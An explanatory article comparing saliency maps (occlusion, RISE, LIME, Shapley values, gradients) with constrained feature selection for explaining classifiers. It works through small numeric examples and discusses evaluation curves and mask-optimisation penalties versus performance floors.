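# Explaining classifiers by removing input features: saliency maps compared with feature selection under an accuracy constraint

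## Explaining a classifier by removing parts of its input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cat" or "dog", or a loan application as "will repay" or "will default". Most current image and text classifiers are neural networks, which have so many learned parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why a particular photograph was classified as a cat. Many tools for explaining such decisions remove part of the input, run the classifier again and check how the output changes.

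Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that explain a classifier by removing features. They showed that three choices define each method: how it removes a feature, what it then measures in the classifier, and how it summarizes the measurements for a person to read. A feature here is any removable part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region, a word or a table column.

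Methods that explain a classifier by removing parts of its input differ in what they return. A saliency map gives every feature of one input an importance score, usually drawn as a heat map. Constrained selection returns as small a set of features as possible with which the classifier still performs at a stated level when all other features are removed.

### The masked input

Write f for the classifier and x for an input with d features. A mask m is a list of d numbers, 1 for each feature to keep and 0 for each feature to remove. A replacement value r stands in for whatever goes. The classifier then receives

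masked input = m·x + (1 − m)·r

where the multiplication runs feature by feature. The replacement is there because most classifiers need a value in every slot and cannot run on an image with holes in it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same formula and also allow mask values between 0 and 1, which blend the original feature with its replacement.

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three columns: income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. Its confidence that an applicant will repay is

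σ(0.1·income − 0.2·debt + 0.3·years − 2.5)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An applicant with the row (48, 12, 6) gets a confidence of 0.85. To remove the job column, set m = (1, 1, 0) and let r be the average applicant, (40, 15, 5). The masked row is (48, 12, 5) and the confidence slips to 0.80. With zeros as the replacement, the masked row is (48, 12, 0), the confidence is 0.48, and the predicted class flips. A zero in that column describes somebody who started work this morning, which is not the same as having no information about the job.

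The formula uses one replacement r at a time. Several of the methods that Covert and colleagues list draw many replacements from the data, apply the formula with each one, and average the classifier's output.

### Three meanings of "performance"

The retained score is the classifier's confidence in its original class when only the kept features remain. For the loan applicant, it is 0.80, compared with 0.85 on the full row. Retained accuracy is the share of masked inputs to which the classifier assigns the true label. Agreement is the share to which it assigns the same class as their unmasked versions, whether or not that class is correct. Covert and colleagues make the same distinctions using loss functions (numerical penalties for a bad output): some methods track the prediction itself, some compare it with the true label, and some compare it with the classifier's output on the full input.

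Accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions. Here are five invented photographs:

| Photograph | True class | Class on full image | Class on masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | dog |
| 4 | dog | cat | dog |
| 5 | cat | dog | cat |

The classifier labels photographs 1, 2 and 3 correctly on the full images, an accuracy of 60%. On the masked images it labels all but photograph 3 correctly, so accuracy rises to 80%. But three of the five decisions have changed, so agreement with the original decisions falls from 100% to 40%. This result suits someone who wants a classifier that runs on fewer pixels, but the kept pixels alone cannot explain why the original classifier called photograph 4 a cat, because its output on those pixels is "dog".

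Accuracy and agreement do limit each other. If accuracy is a before masking and b after, the classifier must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, so agreement cannot be lower than that. The agreement in the table equals this minimum (0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4). A classifier that is 76% accurate both before and after masking is guaranteed only 52% agreement. High agreement limits accuracy much more tightly, because accuracy cannot change by more than the share of decisions that change. With 98% agreement, accuracy stays within two percentage points of its original value.

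Agreement changes only when the predicted class changes, so in a two-class problem the retained score can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without affecting it. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of explanation methods for networks that take graphs as input, defines both a class-based and a probability-based measure and describes the second as more sensitive. There is no standard choice. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring explanation quality, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and found no shared protocol.

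### A ranking of features and a set of features

The difference between ranking features and selecting a set of them can matter a good deal, even though a saliency map's ranking can be turned into a set by keeping the top few features. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of this.

Camburu and colleagues use a model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" therefore scores 0.9. They rank its words by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A word's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. "Good" gets 0.417,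 "nice" 0.367 and "very" 0.116.

If only the two top-ranked words are kept, the input contains "nice" but not "very good", and the model returns 0.7. The pair that keeps the full score of 0.9 is "good" and "very", which rank first and last. Camburu and colleagues argue that both explanations are correct. "Nice" ranks in the top two because the model relies on it whenever "good" is missing, and the Shapley value averages over such cases. The pair shows only which words are enough to produce this score on this review.

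A better ranking would not solve the problem, because no single ranking of the words in the film review gives the best set at every size. The best single word to keep is "nice", with a score of 0.7, but the best two are "very" and "good", so a ranking that starts with "nice" cannot have the best pair as its top two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states the condition for one ranking to give the best set at every size, which is that the best set of n features always lies inside the best set of n + 1. The film review fails this condition at n = 1. Sarpong and Commey warn that the axioms behind Shapley scores computed over a whole dataset do not by themselves make the scores suitable for choosing a subset.

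### Insertion and deletion curves

The usual test of a feature ranking removes or restores features in ranked order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both versions for images in *RISE*. A deletion curve plots the classifier's confidence in the predicted class against the share of pixels removed, starting from the full image and removing the most important pixels first. If the map ranks the decisive pixels first, confidence drops early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve plots confidence as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

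For d features, the areas are averages over every step:

insertion area = (1/d) · Σ (score with only the top i features kept), for i = 1 to d

deletion area = (1/d) · Σ (score with the top i features removed), for i = 1 to d

The film review is small enough to do by hand, since only three of its words affect the score.

| Order | Scores during insertion | Insertion area | Scores during deletion | Deletion area |
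|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice, very (Shapley) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.23 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.47 |

Of the six possible orders, the Shapley order has the best deletion area but only the fourth-best insertion area. The other order in the table has the best insertion area but does badly on deletion. The two scores also disagree on real images. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion gives better scores to maps that concentrate on a few sharp regions, and insertion gives them to more spread-out maps. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion begins far from it. However, deletion is sensitive to the replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), changing only that value reordered more than 15 saliency methods under the deletion score.

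Each area averages over all sizes, so a ranking with a good area can still do poorly at the size of interest. For example, at two words, the Shapley order retains 0.7, although 0.9 was possible. A feature-compression curve avoids this problem by choosing which features to keep separately for each size.

### One input or a dataset, a frozen classifier or a retrained one

Explanations of single decisions can use a different mask for each input. Using one mask for a whole dataset is more restrictive, and makes sense mainly when each feature has the same meaning in every input. The debt column always records debt, but the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. Covert and colleagues point out that when the objective is performance averaged over a dataset, searching for a small set of features that performs well is ordinary feature selection, which statisticians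 and engineers used long before it was considered a form of explanation.

Averages can also mislead when the masks do vary from input to input. At 95% agreement over a dataset, the classifier assigns one masked input in twenty to a different class, and for those inputs the kept features fail to reproduce the decision they were supposed to explain.

The results also depend on which classifier runs on the masked inputs. Frozen evaluation uses the original classifier unchanged, while retrained evaluation trains a new classifier on masked inputs and tests that. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the results can differ. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant. Accuracy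 on clean images was 76.68%. On the masked images, the frozen network's accuracy was 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of the images correctly, but the original network could use almost none of it.

Hooker and colleagues found the same gap in artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. The frozen model's accuracy fell quickly all the same, whereas the retrained models lost nothing until the informative features began to go. (All 16 features also shared a common noise signal, so the original model had probably learned to use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four.)

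The most serious drawback of retraining is that the new network is not the one that needed explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that retraining requires more computation and can leak the true label. Such a leak can occur when the mask depends on the label, because the pattern of missing features may then reveal the label to the new network. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) objects that retraining tests which variables matter to a model's accuracy in general, not which ones matter to a specific prediction. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking saliency methods by retrained scores alone, since those scores partly depend on the structure of the data.

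Claims about what a particular classifier relies on therefore require frozen evaluation, despite the problems caused by unfamiliar masked inputs. Retrained evaluation supports claims about how much usable information the kept features contain. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* proposes avoiding this choice by fine-tuning the classifier on masked inputs before explaining it, so that the explained model and the tested model are the same. This works only if one is free to modify the classifier.

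### What constrained selection requires and a saliency map does not

A gradient map is a saliency map that takes the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score would change if the feature changed by a tiny amount. Unlike some other saliency maps, it is computed without removing any features, so it does not show how the classifier behaves without them.

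For the loan applicant, the derivatives are about 0.013 for income, −0.026 for debt and 0.039 for years in the job, so the job column ranks first by size and income last. Replacing each column in turn with the average applicant's value gives the opposite order, lowering the confidence by 0.13 for income, 0.10 for debt and 0.04 for the job. The orders differ because the derivative measures the effect of one more unit, and this applicant is eight units above the average in income but only one above it in job years. Sarpong and Commey describe a further problem called saturation, in which the score is locally flat, so a feature can have a derivative near zero even though removing it changes the prediction substantially.

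Maps made by perturbation are different because they query the classifier after each change. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their two curves, covers an image with many random masks, runs the classifier on every masked copy, and scores each pixel by the classifier's average confidence over the masks that kept it. RISE does not require the features it highlights to preserve performance jointly. Each pixel's score is an average over many different sets that contained it, and RISE may never have tested the top-scored pixels together with all the others masked. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) criticizes most saliency methods more broadly for not first defining what makes a region important and for seeking validation only afterwards.

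Constrained selection starts from the requirement:

minimise the number of kept features, subject to P(m) ≥ t

Here P is one of the three performance measures and t is the performance floor, the lowest value of P that a selection may have. A set of features is a sufficient set if it meets the floor when all other features are removed. For the film review, a floor of 0.9 on the retained score gives "very" and "good", and a floor of 0.7 gives "nice" alone. The selection depends on the floor, and just as much on the replacement value and the classifier used for the test. The top-scored features of a saliency map may meet the same floor, and one query to the classifier is enough to check, but the procedure for making the map doesn't require them to.

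## Making a saliency map by perturbation, and what the map does not guarantee

The best-known methods for making a saliency map by perturbation are occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values. All four run the classifier on masked copies of one input. They differ in which masks they use and how they turn the resulting scores into one number per feature.

A classifier with three features makes the differences easy to follow, because it has only eight possible masks. Its score is

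score = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed. The input to explain has all three features present. One could think of a cat detector that needs to see an ear, with either ear doing equally well, and gains some further confidence from whiskers. These are all the scores it can produce:

| Features kept | none | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | x1, x3 | x2, x3 | all |
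|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time. For an image, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the full image and note its score for the class of interest.
2. Cover a square patch with a plain colour and run the classifier again.
3. Record the drop in the score at the patch's position.
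4. Slide the patch along and repeat until it has visited the whole image.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a grey square in this way to test whether an image network recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the most probable label to "tennis ball".

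The user chooses the patch size, how far the patch moves each time and what to fill it with. Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion on 224-by-224-pixel images with a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. That gives 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 441 classifier calls plus one for the full image.

For the three-feature classifier, removing either x1 or x2 alone leaves the score at 1.0 because the other is still there. Removing x3 lowers it to 0.7. The drops are therefore 0 for x1 and x2 and 0.3 for x3, so x3 ranks first.

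### RISE

For the random masks in RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a 7×7 grid whose cells are 1 or 0 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and cut an image-sized window out of it at a random offset. The coarse grid has two purposes. Masking pixels independently can make the classifier's score jump about for tiny changes in the image, and it would also create vastly more masks to sample from. After N masks, the importance of pixel i is

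Σ (score on masked image k × value of mask k at pixel i) / (N × average mask value)

This estimates the average score over the masks that kept the pixel. The user sets the grid size, the probability of keeping a cell and N. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the image network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, about 18 times as many calls as their occlusion maps needed. With the extra calls, the ResNet-50 maps had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.142 for occlusion (lower is better), and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.662 (higher is better). Even 8,000 masks are a tiny sample of the 2^49 possible grids, and some of the maps contain visible noise.

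With only three features, one can average over all the masks exactly. Four of the eight masks keep x1, with scores of 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, so x1 gets 0.85. By symmetry x2 gets 0.85 as well. The masks that keep x3 have scores of 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which also average 0.85. (A feature with no effect at all would get 0.7, the average over all eight masks, so only differences between RISE scores mean anything.)

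The tie depends on keeping each feature with probability 0.5. At a probability of 0.25, x1 and x2 get 0.775 and x3 gets 0.663. At 0.75, x1 and x2 get 0.925 and x3 gets 0.963, so the ranking reverses even though the classifier is the same. This happens because x1 makes a large difference when x2 is removed but adds nothing when x2 is kept, and x2 is usually removed at 0.25 and usually kept at 0.75.

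### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and reads the importance scores off that model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels).
2. Make N masked copies, drawing at random how many parts to keep and which ones.
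3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. Select at most K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear model to the scores using those parts.

The coefficients of the linear model are the importance scores. Making a map takes N classifier calls. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds with N = 5,000, but explaining one from the image network Inception took around ten minutes. The user must choose the parts and the distance measure, as well as N, σ and K. Since the copies are random, two runs can produce different maps.

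LIME's coefficients for the three-feature classifier depend strongly on σ. Suppose LIME fits all eight masks, with no limit on K and with D² equal to the number of removed features. With σ = 1 the coefficients are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.30. As σ grows, the copies with many missing features get more weight and the coefficients approach 0.30 each. As σ shrinks, they approach 0, 0 and 0.30, which are the occlusion drops. Covert and colleagues proved that, in general, the same regression reproduces occlusion under one weighting of the masks and Shapley values under another.

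A linear model cannot represent the maximum of two features, whatever the value of σ. The equal-weight fit is off by 0.15 on each of the eight scores. For example, it predicts 0.55 for x1 alone, where the classifier returns 0.7. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can be too non-linear for a faithful linear explanation even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the masked copies and showing the result to the user.

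### Shapley values

One can also write the Shapley value, an average over orderings, as a sum over sets of features. If v(S) is the score when only the features in set S remain, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factorials count the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

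In the three-feature classifier, x1 adds 0.6 if x2 is missing and nothing if x2 is present. Since x1 comes before x2 in half of the orderings, it averages 0.3, and so does x2. Feature x3 always adds 0.3, so all three features tie.

The three values sum to 0.9, the difference between the full score of 1.0 and the empty score of 0.1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it along with two other conditions. The first is that absent features get zero, and the second is that a feature's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Local accuracy applies to the sum over all features, but the sum over a subset need not match the classifier's score when only that subset is kept.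 For example, adding the Shapley value of x1 to the empty score gives 0.4, but the classifier's score with only x1 kept is 0.7.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires all 2^d subsets of d features, which is over a million for 20 features, so software samples them. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP draws masks and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with mask weights chosen to recover Shapley values. The weights are largest for masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits. The user sets the number of samples and the replacement values. Averaging over several replacements per mask multiplies the number of calls to the classifier.

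### Gradient maps

Gradient maps need far less computation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained the derivative of the class score for every pixel in a single backward pass, the same calculation used to train a network. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, note that some authors reserve the term "saliency map" for this kind of map. It requires no patch or replacement value, but it does require access to the network's internals. Saturation can hide a feature from both gradient maps and occlusion. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a network whose output stops rising once two inputs sum to more than 1. With both inputs at 1, the gradient for each is zero,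 and setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, so both methods miss the pair. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. Its scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. According to *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), the path usually takes 20 to 300 steps, so the method needs more computation than a plain gradient but less than RISE.

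### Turning the scores into a set

Three of the four perturbation procedures can produce a tie on this classifier, and three of them can also put x3 first:

| Procedure | What a feature's score measures | Classifier calls | x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop when that feature alone goes | One per feature or patch position, plus one | 0, 0, 0.30 |
| RISE, keeping half | Average score over masks that keep it | N | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 |
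| LIME, σ = 1 | Coefficient in a weighted linear fit | N | 0.16, 0.16, 0.30 |
| Shapley values | Average rise when it joins the others | 2^d exactly, or N by sampling | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

With a performance floor of 0.65 on the retained score, keeping x1 alone is enough, with a score of 0.7, and so is keeping x2 alone. The occlusion ranking puts x3 first, but x3 alone retains only 0.4, so anyone following the ranking has to keep two features instead of one. LIME with σ = 1 leads to the same result. RISE and Shapley values produce ties, which give no reason to prefer x1 or x2 to x3.

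At a floor of 0.75, occlusion does better. The smallest sufficient sets are now {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, which both retain 1.0, and the top two features in the occlusion ranking form one of these pairs. Breaking the Shapley tie by taking x1 and x2 gives 0.7, which is below the floor.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes top-k sufficiency, which checks a map's top features by comparing the classifier's confidence on the full input with its confidence on the k highest-ranked features alone. The gap is 0.6 for the top feature in the occlusion ranking, but it would be 0.3 for x1. This test can reject a selection, but even if a selection passes, a smaller set might also pass. Mask optimisation searches directly for a small region that preserves the score.

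*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) proposes that, ideally, the top-ranked feature is both the most necessary and the most sufficient, and both qualities decline down the ranking. No ranking of the three-feature classifier's features can meet this ideal, at least if we measure necessity by how much the score drops when a feature is removed and sufficiency by the score when only that feature is kept. By those measures, x3 is the most necessary feature but the least sufficient.

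### Redundancy, interaction and averaging

Occlusion gives x1 and x2 zero because they are redundant, so removing either one alone does not change the score. Removing both would lower the score by 0.6, twice the drop for x3, but occlusion removes both only if one patch covers them. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a group of correlated features that together matter a lot. A larger patch may cover such a group, but only if the features are close together, and it makes the map blurrier.

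Shapley values can also have the opposite problem, giving credit to features that a selection could drop. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with independent noise added at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add nothing to the prediction. But if one scores each set of variables by how much of the outcome's variance it explains, the Shapley values are 0.33 for X1, 0.83 for X2 and 1.83 for X3. The credit for X1 and X2 comes from the orderings where they appear before X3. Selecting every variable with a positive score would therefore keep all three, when X3 alone is enough.

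Interaction creates a further difficulty, because very different classifiers can have the same Shapley values. Replace the maximum in the three-feature classifier with a minimum:

score = 0.1 + 0.6·min(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3

Now x1 and x2 are useful only together. Each still adds 0.6 in half of the orderings, so the Shapley values are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. But keeping only x1 gives a score of 0.1, below the floor of 0.65, and the smallest sufficient set is now x1 and x2. Occlusion does distinguish the two classifiers, since its drops change from 0, 0 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. However, those drops add up to 1.5, more than the whole score, because the first two both count the same loss of 0.6.

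*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) looked for this ambiguity in random forests trained on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. The task was to distinguish redundant features, for which others can substitute, from gated ones, whose effect depends on other features. Using a feature's own Shapley value alone gave an accuracy of 0.59, close to chance. Splitting that value into a main effect and an interaction part raised the accuracy to 0.66, and adding the total attribution of the remaining features raised it to 0.96. So in practice, a full set of Shapley quantities can contain the information that a single bar in a feature importance chart lacks.

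The ambiguity arises because each Shapley value is an average. In the original classifier, the 0.3 for x1 is the average of 0.6 and 0, and adding x1 to a set of features never raises the score by 0.3.

### What maps do better than selections

Selection with an accuracy floor of 0.65 returns only x1 or only x2. A reader who saw only "x1" could conclude that the classifier ignores x2. Covert and colleagues object that selection methods are liable to pick only one member of a correlated group. A Shapley map of the same classifier gives x1 and x2 equal scores and shows that x3 matters too. Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete of the summaries they compared.

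Lundberg and Lee found that averaging can also match people's intuitions. They told 52 people about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned a joint profit equal to the highest score, then asked how much each man contributed to the $5. The most common answer was $3, $2 and nothing, the Shapley values. A sufficient set would contain only the man who scored 5. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because a story about dividing money prompts people to think about fair shares. Camburu and colleagues also note that Lundberg and Lee do not report what instructions the participants received.

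Maps can also show evidence against a decision, which a small sufficient set tends to leave out. Camburu and colleagues built a model that adds up the sentiments in a beer review. For a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the smell and the taste cancel and the total is 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are enough to reproduce that total, so the smallest sufficient set omits the complaint about the taste. The Shapley map assigns 0.40 to "good" and −0.23 to "bad". A reader can see from it that something in the review counted against the beer, though the exact cancellation is not obvious.

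For images, one can make a separate map for each class that the network considers. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and found that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) found that a network's accuracy rose when they removed a small share of the pixels that RISE or occlusion had marked as irrelevant. They suggest that this may be because the negative scores in those maps identify pixels that favour a wrong class. Maps with only positive scores produced no such gain.

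A saliency map doesn't require the user to set a minimum score, which is an advantage when looking for faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A sufficient set of words might have exposed the same fault, but the user would first have had to decide how much of the score the set should preserve.

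Maps also often take less computation than sufficient sets. A gradient map takes one backward pass and an occlusion map takes a few hundred calls to the classifier, whereas guaranteeing that a sufficient set is the smallest possible can require testing every subset. RISE and Kernel SHAP take thousands of calls for a single input. When there is enough computation for both, Camburu and colleagues recommend looking at a map and a sufficient set together. In the three-feature classifier, a sufficient set containing only x1 shows that x2 is dispensable, and the Shapley value of 0.3 for x2 shows that the classifier uses x2 when x1 is missing.

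## Optimising a mask: penalties, size limits and performance floors

Mask optimisation treats the mask as a list of adjustable numbers, runs the classifier on the masked input, and changes the numbers to improve the result. A good mask is small and has a high retained score, and there are three standard ways to combine these aims. In what follows, S(m) is the retained score under mask m, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is the number of kept features if every value is 0 or 1.

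- **Penalty:** maximise S(m) − λ·|m|
- **Size limit:** maximise S(m), subject to |m| ≤ k
- **Performance floor:** minimise |m|, subject to S(m) ≥ t

The user chooses one number in each case: the size limit k, the floor t, or the penalty weight λ, which is how much a feature must add to the score to be worth keeping.

A penalty, a size limit and a performance floor can all select the same features. For the classifier whose features are two interchangeable ears and whiskers, the best retained scores with 0, 1, 2 and 3 features are 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0. A size limit of 1, a floor of 0.65 and a penalty with any λ between 0.3 and 0.6 all select one ear. At λ = 0.4, for example, the penalised scores for the four sizes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2.

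### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the penalty form. They described two "games". The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and the preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high:

deletion: minimise λ·|1 − m| + S(m)

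preservation: minimise λ·|m| − S(m)

Here |1 − m| is the amount removed. The preservation game is the penalty formulation above with the signs reversed.

The two games can pick out different regions when features are redundant. In the ear example, keeping one ear retains a score of 0.7, but lowering the score to 0.4 requires removing both ears. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, found that such mismatches are common in real images. In some, almost any part of the image is enough to keep the class, and in others removing almost any part changes it. One response is to optimise both objectives together. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained networks to output masks and got the best maps this way, judged mainly by how well they located objects.

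Fong and Vedaldi let mask values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 so that they could use gradient descent, which improves the mask in many small steps. For GoogLeNet, an image network, they mostly played the deletion game, with a blurred image as the replacement:

1. Start from the smallest circle at the centre of the image whose blurring causes 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole image would cause.
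2. Enlarge the mask, a grid of 28×28 values, by a factor of 8 to cover the image, and smooth it.
3. Blur the image where the mask removes it, with a random shift of a few pixels between mask and image, and run the classifier.
4. Adjust the 784 mask values in the direction that improves the objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 iterations.

The coarse grid and the random shift guard against patterns that fool the classifier, which gradient descent is good at finding. Without enough protection, one deletion mask added intricate swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp-edged marks in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Both masks did well on the objective because GoogLeNet no longer recognised either image, but they were little help in understanding what the network relies on in ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colours and noise produced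 such patterns more easily than blur, because they can create sharp colour contrasts.

Their third protection was a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so discourages intricate shapes. The full deletion objective was

minimise λ₁·|1 − m| + λ₂·TV(m) + average S(m) over random shifts

with λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01.

To test whether the masks still depended on fine detail, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, made them binary and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier's scores fell quickly whether they replaced the masked region with blur, noise or a constant colour, even though they had optimised the masks only with blur. This is good evidence that the masks found regions that matter to the classifier. In one photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring the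 spoon and the jar separately by hand confirmed that the spoon had more effect on the score, possibly because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

The extra penalties also affect which regions the method can find. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their maps were poor when objects were very small, and attributed this to the size and smoothness terms. But according to *EXP-CAM* (2025), a size penalty without a smoothness term often produces scattered specks. That method adds total variation and a penalty on m − m², which is zero only when a mask value m is exactly 0 or 1. It also adds a "robustness constraint", which tests whether the classifier still predicts the class when random noise replaces everything outside the mask. The objective treats this constraint as another penalty, so a mask can violate it if the other terms improve enough.

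### Why a penalty is not a constraint

A penalty weight specifies neither the size of the mask nor the score it must keep. For some sizes, no weight works at all. Take a classifier with two features:

score = 0.1 + 0.2·max(x1, x2) + 0.6·min(x1, x2)

Its best scores with 0, 1 and 2 features are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The penalised scores for three choices of λ are:

| λ | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Selected size |
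|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

No value of λ selects size 1. The first feature adds only 0.2 to the score, so size 1 does at least as well as size 0 only if λ is at most 0.2. The second feature adds 0.6, so size 1 does at least as well as size 2 only if λ is at least 0.6. But a floor of 0.25 or a size limit of 1 selects size 1 directly.

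On a graph of best score against size, a straight line from the score at size 0 to the score at size 2 passes through 0.5 at size 1, above the actual score of 0.3. A penalty can select only points that no such line passes above, so it cannot select size 1. Features that are worth much more together than separately produce dips of this kind.

The version of the ear classifier that needs both ears is a borderline case, because each extra feature adds exactly 0.3 to the best score. The best scores with zero to three features are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Any λ below 0.3 therefore keeps all three features, and any higher λ keeps none, but a performance floor of 0.65 selects the two ears.

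Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties to enforce strict requirements in deep learning generally. They first argue, as above, that a fixed weight can miss some of the best available trade-offs, whereas constraints can reach all of them. They also argue that even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and the penalty method needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. Optimising a mask takes far less time than training a network, but the right λ can differ between inputs, so the search may have to be repeated for every image.

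Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the Lagrangian approach, which adjusts the weight during the optimisation. For a mask with a performance floor, the weight on the score would rise whenever the retained score was below t and fall whenever it was above, so the user would set t without having to guess the weight. However, on a small problem where every fixed weight failed, the approach found the right answer only when the weight updates were suitably damped. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that penalties may be better when small size is a preference rather than a requirement.

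### Fixing the area and then sweeping it

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Vedaldi and Mandela Patrick objected that the three terms of the earlier objective (a classifier score, an area and a measure of roughness) are "not commensurate". Nothing determines how to weight them against each other, and different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

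They solved this by fixing the area. For each area a, they looked for the mask of exactly that area with the highest retained score. They also searched only among masks that were smooth by construction, which let them drop the smoothness penalty. The area is then the only remaining choice that defines the problem, and Sarpong and Commey credit this change with removing the sensitivity to λ.

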